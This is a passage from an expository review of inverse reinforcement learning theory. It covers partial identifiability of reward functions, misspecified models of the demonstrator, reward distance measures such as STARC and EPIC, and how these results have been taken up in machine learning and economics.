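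They also had a standard way to remove the ambiguity, by assuming that the reward for one "anchor" action in each state is known. In the example with two rooms, assuming that staying put is worth 0 in both rooms would rule out the shaped reward, under which staying in B is worth -1. The anchor assumption leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as there are independent choice probabilities. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, use it to recover a unique reward function. They note that any anchor works if the goal is only to find some reward function that explains the behaviour.

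A wrong anchor is more serious for economists, because they often want to predict how people would respond to a new policy. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor can fit past choices perfectly and still make bad predictions. Their example is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and so has little data on how people behave when those taxes are low. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol made most people better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. Those predictions could be wrong if the estimated preferences were wrong.

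### Two results from 2021

Two groups brought the question into IRL theory in 2021. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied demonstrators who maximise reward plus an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda$. They proved that for any policy $\pi$ that sometimes takes every action, and any function $v$ on the states, exactly one reward function produces $\pi$ and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

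$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 10 missing numbers are the values of the states.

The formula shows that behaviour mixes what an agent wants now with what it expects to gain later. A student who spends the evening revising may enjoy the subject or may only want to pass the exam. If we set every $v(s)$ to zero, we get a reward function under which she revises only for the sake of revising. This reward function explains her behaviour as well as any other candidate, but it poorly predicts what she will do if the university cancels the exam.

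Cao and colleagues also proved that observing two agents with the same reward function is often enough to determine that function, up to an added constant, if the agents have different discount factors or live in different environments. Suppose a second agent moves between rooms A and B with a discount factor of 0.5. With the shaped reward from before, it would get $9 - (0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 8$ by moving from A to B and staying there, so it would usually go to B. With a reward of zero, it would have no preference. We can therefore use its behaviour to distinguish two reward functions that we couldn't tell apart from the first agent's behaviour.

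The method works when the two agents' situations differ enough that any change to the rewards, other than adding a constant, would alter the behaviour of at least one agent. Cao and colleagues caution that if the situations differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) considered agents that act for a fixed number of steps. A deadline can remove the ambiguity caused by shaping, because an agent might finish in a state with high potential and keep the bonus it would otherwise lose by leaving. For environments without chance events, they gave necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the rewards up to a constant, and efficient algorithms for checking those conditions.

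Roughly, there must be some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state and taking any action. Suppose instead that a worker has to alternate between home and the office. Raising every reward at home by the same amount would not change her behaviour, because she spends the same days at home whatever she does. Behaviour also can't reveal the rewards if the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. The agent then behaves the same way whether one state is worth 10 more than the others or all are worth the same.

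Kim and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody in the IRL literature had formally studied the problem before, but Cao and colleagues say that their first preprint predates Kim's paper. Skalse and colleagues' preprint, released in March 2022, cites both papers. It also acknowledges the economists' work, and it takes from econometrics the idea of describing ambiguity instead of making assumptions that remove it.

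The safety researchers were therefore not the first to find that shaping is the main ambiguity in noisy behaviour. They extended the result to rewards that depend on the next state and to demonstrators who are Boltzmann-rational or optimal. According to their paper, nobody had previously given a formal characterisation of the ambiguity in preferences over courses of events. Their framework for comparing kinds of data and uses goes beyond the 2021 papers, although economists had a related idea. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some predictions about new policies are reliable even when rewards are ambiguous.

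### When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown

All these results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her *planner*, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly and has to find a pair for which $p(R) = \pi$.

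Any reward function will fit, because we can always choose a planner that produces $\pi$ from it. Consider a man who buys a lottery ticket every week. He may want to be rich and misjudge the odds, or he may enjoy the suspense. He may even want to lose money and be choosing an effective way to do it. Seeing him go to work doesn't rule out this last explanation, because he may be good at losing money in shops but bad at it everywhere else. Watching him in more situations doesn't settle the matter as long as we allow any planner.

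The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Anybody who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. With a little extra code, one can turn the policy into a pair that fits but is absurd. For example, the person may want nothing and follow $\pi$ blindly. She may get a reward for doing exactly what $\pi$ prescribes and seek immediate reward, or she may get a penalty for doing so and seek immediate penalties.
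3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

They also show that reversing any explanation adds almost no complexity. If the planner $-p$ is defined by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, then applying it to $-R$ gives the original policy, since the two minus signs cancel. The explanation that a person wants something and pursues it fairly well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that she wants the opposite and pursues it very badly. A robot that relied on simplicity alone might try to help her by giving her the opposite of what she wants.

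How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long. Their theorem covers languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers. This restriction seems fair, since ordinary programming languages meet it.

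They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible planner would need a lot of detail about human error. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. These arguments are reasonable, but the problem of reversed explanations doesn't depend on them.

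People constantly infer one another's goals and usually agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a small set that would be enough to infer goals from behaviour. They describe one early attempt as promising. Its algorithm starts with a planner that is close to rational and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

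Sometimes a suitable assumption is easy to find. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that the server wants to win the game. From this and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could infer what players believed about their chances with different serves. The assumption that players want to win comes from outside the data, as the theorem requires, but few people would dispute it.

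IRL researchers almost always assume a behavioural model anyway, which weakens the theorem as a practical objection to IRL. The theorem shows that more data or a general preference for simplicity can't replace this assumption, but it doesn't establish how much harm a wrong assumption does.

### Demonstrators who teach

The demonstrators so far have acted as though nobody were watching. A person who wants a robot to learn her preferences can teach it more by choosing informative actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the reward function's parameters.

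Suppose the human picks one fruit while the robot watches, and the robot then either picks ten pears or gathers nuts worth 5. An apple is worth 1 to her, and a pear is worth either 0.9 or nothing, which the robot considers equally likely. If she ignores the robot, she takes an apple in both cases, so the robot learns nothing about pears. It expects picking ten pears to yield 4.5, so it gathers nuts instead, and the apple and nuts together are worth 6.

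If she likes pears, she can instead take a pear to show the robot this. She loses 0.1 by doing so, but the robot then picks pears worth 9, for a total of 9.9. If she doesn't like pears, she takes an apple, and the total is 6 as before. The average rises from 6 to 7.95. This works only if the robot interprets her choice as teaching. A robot that expected her simply to take the best fruit could not explain her choice of a pear.

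Larger games of this kind are hard to solve. The original method converts the game into a problem with a single decision maker, who in effect chooses what the human would do under each possible reward function. With 4 human actions and 10 possible reward functions, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations to consider at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human already knows the reward function to avoid searching these combinations, whose number grows exponentially with the number of reward functions. Their method also works for some humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human did teach, and the robot achieved more by interpreting her actions as teaching.

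Both papers are by Berkeley researchers interested in AI alignment. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) discusses the 2016 paper as related work, mainly to distinguish its own approach. In the 2021 paper, the learning agent has to cooperate with a partner whose task may be completely different, so copying the partner would not help.

### Reception in machine learning and economics

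Skalse and colleagues published their paper at ICML, where Ng and Russell introduced IRL algorithms in 2000. IRL is a branch of machine learning, so ICML is one of the field's own venues.

IRL theorists cited the paper quickly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) cited the preprint within about six months, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites it with the two 2021 papers on the same problem. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) cites both the paper and Skalse and Abate's later work on misspecification, and *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the paper alongside Rust's study of bus engines. These are background citations, the second step of adoption, and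 they don't show that any proof or algorithm relies on the paper's theorems.

There is clearer evidence that others have used Cao and colleagues' result. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it, along with a later result by other researchers, from finite environments to much more general ones, such as those with continuous states and actions. It proves that even there, shaping and changes to rewards for zero-probability events are the only changes that behaviour cannot reveal. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also cites them on the ambiguity, and uses the logarithm of the observed policy, which is the reward function one gets by setting every $v(s)$ to zero, as a convenient representative of all the candidates. But Cao and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to a problem within IRL, whose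 roots they trace to control theory and economics, and do not motivate it by AI safety, so its success is not an example of a field adopting a safety result.

Economists have begun to include IRL in their surveys. Rawat and Rust's article in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Economics and Finance* presents Cao's theorem about two environments as one way to solve the identification problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Skalse and colleagues as well, on the point that many rewards can explain the same behaviour or preferences. The citation appears in a discussion of language models trained on human preferences, which warns economists not to treat the learned reward as a measure of welfare. This citation reaches the fourth step, inclusion in a survey, and concerns preference data, where the safety researchers' contribution was newest. The same survey describes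 the link between econometrics and IRL as "an emerging working-paper literature".

The theorems appear less in robotics and other applied work, perhaps because many applications can tolerate the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which researchers inferred the preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. The model has 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping rank all routes between the same two places in the same order, so a route planner can use either.

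## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires a model of how the demonstrator behaves, and most theorems on partial identifiability assume that this model is correct. It is never exactly correct, and data from human subjects differ detectably from data that the standard models generate. Skalse and Abate asked how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward function stops being good enough.

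Suppose the demonstrator follows a behavioural model $g$, but the learner assumes a different model $f$. If her true reward function is $R^*$, the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$. With unlimited data, it settles on some reward function $R_h$ that explains this policy under its own model:

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

Some errors are harmless. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ chooses between two options whose values differ by 2. She picks the better one 88% of the time. A learner that assumes $\beta = 2$ concludes that the values differ by only 1. It halves every other difference in value too, so it still ranks the options correctly.

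### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate use two standards for "good enough". The weaker one requires $R_h$ and $R^*$ to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a robot can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant can turn one into the other.

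Call two reward functions equivalent if they meet the chosen standard. Then $f$ is *robust to misspecification with* $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
2. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, they are also equivalent.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

Condition 1 matters most because it guarantees that the learner's answer is good enough. Condition 2 requires the learner to also succeed when its model is right. Without it, a learner that confuses two very different reward functions could count as robust merely because this demonstrator never behaves in the way that causes the confusion. Condition 3 excludes behaviour that is impossible under the learner's model, such as a random choice when the model allows only deterministic ones. Condition 4 only keeps the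 word "misspecification" meaningful.

If $f$ satisfies condition 2, there is a simple description of every error it tolerates. It is robust to $g$ if and only if $g$ differs from $f$ and

$$g = f \circ t,$$

where $t$ replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. In other words, the demonstrator must act exactly as the learner's model predicts for somebody with an equivalent reward function. To find all the tolerable errors, one therefore needs only a list of the changes that preserve equivalence.

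### Which errors each model tolerates

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Wrong temperature |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Wrong weight on randomness |

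A learner that assumes the demonstrator acts optimally treats mistakes as optimal too, so a single habitual mistake changes its conclusion. Even when the assumption is correct, the learner fails the stricter standard of ranking all policies, because knowing the best policy isn't enough to rank the others.

The Boltzmann model is much more robust. A learner that uses it still finds the optimal policies under almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as the best action in each state remains the demonstrator's most likely one. Her temperature may even depend on her reward function, so she may be more careful if she cares more about the outcome. But if she is more careful in some states than in others, the learner can rank policies incorrectly, although it will still find the optimal ones.

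These conditions exclude some demonstrators who seem reasonable, including some who maximise causal entropy. Suppose a demonstrator can take a treat worth 1 or enter a corridor with ten doors that lead to nothing. Her discount factor is 0.9, and her bonus for randomness has a weight of 1. Choosing a door at random earns her a bonus of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, worth about 2.07 after discounting, so she enters the corridor 75% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that she dislikes the treat or wants something behind the doors.

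### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. For example, a commuter can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way. She gets a reward of 1 for going straight and nothing for anything else. Her discount factor is 0.9 and she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, so she goes straight 73% of the time.

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 correctly infers that going straight is worth 1 more than the detour. But once she is at the café, all she can do is leave, so her behaviour doesn't show how the value of the detour divides between arriving and leaving. The learner could settle on a reward of 95 for arriving and −100 for leaving. By its own reckoning, the detour is then worth

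$$95 - 0.95 \times 100 = 0,$$

which fits the data perfectly. With her real discount factor, the same rewards make the detour worth

$$95 - 0.9 \times 100 = 5,$$

more than the 1 for going straight. A robot that planned her journeys with the inferred rewards and the correct discount factor would stop at the café every time.

Potential shaping causes the problem. The inferred rewards come from assigning a potential of 100 to the café and 0 to home and work, so arriving at the café adds $0.95 \times 100 = 95$ to the reward and leaving subtracts 100. These two changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.95 but not at any other.

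Skalse and Abate proved that the same thing can happen under any behavioural model that shaping leaves unchanged, which covers nearly every model with ordinary discounting. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. They found this surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and it is hard to tell afterwards which one a person used.

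### The wrong dynamics

A learner can also be wrong about what actions do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent walking on a grid with a slippery floor. If the agent tries to go right, it is equally likely to move right, up and right, or down and right, and the other directions work similarly.

One reward function that fits the example gives 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any move with a leftward one. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for sliding diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both, since $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$, so both produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where the agent goes exactly where it intends, the first favours going right and the second favours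 going left.

A learner that wrongly believes the floor is dry can infer the opposite of the demonstrator's preferences. A demonstrator who wrongly believes the floor is slippery would cause the same error, because her policy depends on what she thinks her actions do.

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate thought that if the learner's discount factor and dynamics were nearly right, the inferred reward function would presumably be nearly right too. To check this, they needed to measure how far apart two reward functions are, but their two standards only classify them as equivalent or not.

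### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Euclidean distance can be a very misleading measure of how much two reward functions differ, though it is the obvious choice. The table uses the example of a vending machine that sells tea, coffee and water and always returns to the same state. It compares several reward functions with one that gives 4 for tea and 1 each for coffee and water.

| Rewards (tea, coffee, water) | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
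|---|---|---|
| 40, 10, 10 | 38.2 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 4.2 | 0.87 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 4.9 | 1 |

The reward function in the top row only multiplies every reward by ten, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, yet it has the largest Euclidean distance. The one in the bottom row reverses the ranking.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances that avoid this problem. The version that Skalse and Abate use takes three steps:

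1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one that shaping and redistribution can turn it into. For the vending machine, this just means subtracting the average, so (4, 1, 1) becomes (2, −1, −1).
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero everywhere. This removes differences of scale.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that is indifferent between all policies is 0.5 away from every one that isn't. (Skalse and Abate also give 0.5 as the distance between two unrelated reward functions, but their formula gives about 0.71.)

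The distance limits how much somebody can lose by optimising the wrong reward function. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy under $R_1$ and $R_2$. If $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. The left side is the regret, the loss under $R_1$ from switching to $\pi_2$. For example, if the true rewards are (4, 1, 1) and an agent uses (4, 2, 0), it sees no harm in switching from a coin toss between tea and water to always buying coffee. Its true return per purchase falls from 2.5 to 1, half the possible range, even though both reward functions agree that tea is best.

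A lower bound of the same form also holds, so a large distance guarantees that some switch of this kind causes a large loss. Any other distance with both bounds differs from STARC by at most constant factors. This is a strong reason to use STARC in theoretical work, though the constants could matter in practice.

### The earlier distances

Two other distances already existed. Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, proposed EPIC in 2020. It removes shaping from each reward function by averaging over a chosen distribution of states and actions, then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two results and takes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ as the distance. Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD in 2022, which uses the environment's dynamics in the averaging step.

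Neither removes redistribution, so EPIC can assign nearly the maximum distance to two reward functions that rank every policy identically. This is partly because Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC not to depend on the environment's dynamics, which redistribution depends on.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. In a second test, with a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distances from samples. The estimates put the reward functions in the right order, but two equivalent reward functions had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, on a scale where opposite reward functions are 2 apart. The error probably arose because the method counts all sampling noise as distance.

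### Small errors with large consequences

In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate replace "equivalent" in their definition with "at most $\epsilon$ apart". The description of tolerable errors stays the same for the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, except that $t$ may now move each reward function by up to $\epsilon$. A wrong temperature or weight on randomness is still harmless.

The guess about discount factors turned out to be wrong, at least as a guarantee. Even if the assumed discount factor is only slightly wrong, no model that shaping leaves unchanged is robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. The same is true of models that redistribution leaves unchanged when the assumed dynamics are slightly wrong. A learner that ignored the data and always returned a reward of zero everywhere would be at most 0.5 from the true reward, so these models can't guarantee a smaller error than that.

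In the café example, suppose the commuter's discount factor were 0.94 instead of 0.9. Rewards of 95 and −100 would then make the detour worth 1, the same as going straight. But rewards of 950 and −1,000 fit the learner's model equally well and make the detour worth 10. The commuter has only one choice, so this reverses the ranking of all policies and puts the inferred reward function at a distance of 1 from the true one.

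Skalse and Abate also considered demonstrators whose policies are always close to what the learner expects. They proved that a model is robust to such deviations exactly when reward functions that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. No continuous model has this property, and both the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models are continuous. For example, a Boltzmann-rational customer with $\beta = 1$ who chooses between tea and coffee buys tea 50.25% of the time if tea is worth 0.01 more to her, and 49.75% of the time if coffee is worth 0.01 more. An observer would need to watch roughly 100,000 purchases to tell these opposite preferences apart with 95% reliability.

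Considering only large reward functions doesn't exclude such cases, because a reward function can be large even when the differences that affect behaviour are small. Rewards of 100.01 for tea and 100 for coffee lead to the same choices as 0.01 and 0.

This last result is less alarming than it sounds. STARC ignores scale by design, so it treats a customer who barely prefers tea like one who hates coffee. A robot that gets the first customer's preference backwards reduces her reward by 0.01 per drink. The results about discount factors and dynamics are more worrying because they also apply to people with strong preferences.

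### Worst cases and typical cases

A model fails the definition if the learner would do badly on a single pair of reward functions, even if it would do well on almost all others. The café example shows how contrived such a pair can be. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the penalty for leaving has to exceed 20, although the commuter's real preference is worth only 1. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would never select that reward function. The grid example requires a person who dislikes walking right but enjoys sliding diagonally to the right.

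Skalse and Abate acknowledge this limitation and suggest a way around it. Suppose the true reward function belongs to some set of likely candidates with 95% probability, and the algorithm always picks from that set when it can. If the model is robust on the set, the learner succeeds with at least 95% probability. The set might contain only simple reward functions, or only those that reward a single transition. In the latter case, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are optimal. But anyone using this approach has to justify their choice of set, and Skalse and Abate don't show that any realistic set is small enough to help yet large enough to contain people's actual preferences.

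Skalse and Abate (2024) develop these ideas in a much longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which brings the results of four conference papers into one framework. It adds results on wider classes of policies and a long appendix on how to incorporate assumptions about the true reward function, the algorithm's preferences among candidates, and probabilities. It also describes experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who simulated many of the biases that psychologists have found. In those experiments, a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

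The theorems don't contradict that hope. They rule out only a guarantee based on behaviour alone, and the experiments cover particular biases, tasks and algorithms. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate an expert can test the result and may never meet a bad case, but someone who wants to know what people value can't check the inferred reward function against the true one.

### Wrong menus and learned biases

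In a 2020 workshop paper on AI safety, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan had already studied one kind of misspecification, in which the learner is wrong about which options the person had. Suppose a diner orders the vegetable curry because the restaurant has run out of fish. A robot that thinks fish was available will conclude that she prefers the curry to fish. Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed that such errors can be catastrophic. Their analysis covers a narrower range of errors than the later theorems, but it identifies a specific mistake that a designer could look for and correct.

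Other researchers have tried to make the behavioural model more accurate. Owain Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays, and Sumeet Singh and colleagues modelled attitudes to risk. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's biases from data, with separate steps for learning the biases and the reward function, but had significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem is an obstacle to learning both at once from the same behaviour.

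The misspecification theorems help these projects by showing which parts of the model need the most care. In the worst-case analysis, estimating a person's temperature precisely matters little, while her discount factor and her beliefs about the environment need much more attention. Luca Viano and colleagues had already proposed an algorithm in 2021 that is less sensitive to wrong dynamics.

### Who uses the distances and the theorems

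Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning measure distances between reward functions, but the clearest recent examples use EPIC, which Gleave and Russell helped to create, rather than STARC. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses EPIC to compare learned rewards with reference rewards. On a furniture-assembly task, its method achieved a distance of 0.07, while the best alternative scored 0.60. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses EPIC in a similar way on simulated robots. Both papers use it in experiments, which is the third step of adoption.

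*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such measurements. It examines methods that repeatedly revise a reward function to improve a robot's performance. Five rounds of revision didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference reward, as measured by EPIC. Closeness to the reference also didn't predict the benchmark score, with overall rank correlations of −0.08 and 0.08 on two sets of tasks. A robot can evidently do well with a reward function quite unlike the reference. This is consistent with the regret bounds, which limit the harm when the distance is small and allow for good results when it is large.

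The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents STARC after EPIC and DARD and explains its upper and lower bounds. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also describes STARC among earlier distances, and calls its advantage in tracking regret marginal. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) reports a score under the name STARC when trying to recover the rewards behind a language model trained to be less toxic. But it presents its method as a tool for auditing alignment, so it is not an example of use outside AI safety.

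EPIC may lead partly because it appeared three years before STARC. It is also easier to apply when the environment's dynamics are unknown. STARC can work from samples of the environment, but the robot-arm test shows that the resulting estimates can be noisy.

The most detailed response from IRL theorists is Lazzati and Metelli (2025), *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They work in Milan, have not co-written any of Skalse's papers and state no safety aim. In a section of their appendix, they object that the earlier framework for deciding when ambiguity is harmless only gives yes-or-no answers. Suppose the data are consistent with two reward functions. Under one, the first option is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. Under the other, they are worth 0.99 and 1. The earlier framework counts this ambiguity as harmful because the best choices differ, but always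 picking the first option loses at most 0.01.

The same objection applies to the 2023 misspecification theorems, and Skalse's own response to it was STARC. Lazzati and Metelli instead measure the loss in the learner's intended task and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss. In their experiment, the learner estimates how strongly Alice prefers one policy to another. The true value is 0.39, but the feedback is consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Their algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary value from that range could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

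Their framework also covers demonstrators who are only within some margin of optimal, which is a much safer assumption than an exact formula for mistakes. The framework includes the earlier condition as a special case, so it builds on Skalse's ideas, but their algorithm and its guarantees don't rely on his theorems. When the goal is to learn the reward function itself, they give Euclidean distance as an example.

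The misspecification theorems have had less influence. Lazzati and Metelli include the 2024 conference paper in their references but don't discuss it in their main text, and Patel and colleagues cite Skalse and Abate only on the ambiguity of rewards. No outside user appears to have relied on the theorems in a proof or an algorithm. That may be because most of them are negative results, which show that a guarantee is impossible without further assumptions but not which assumptions the designer of an algorithm should make.
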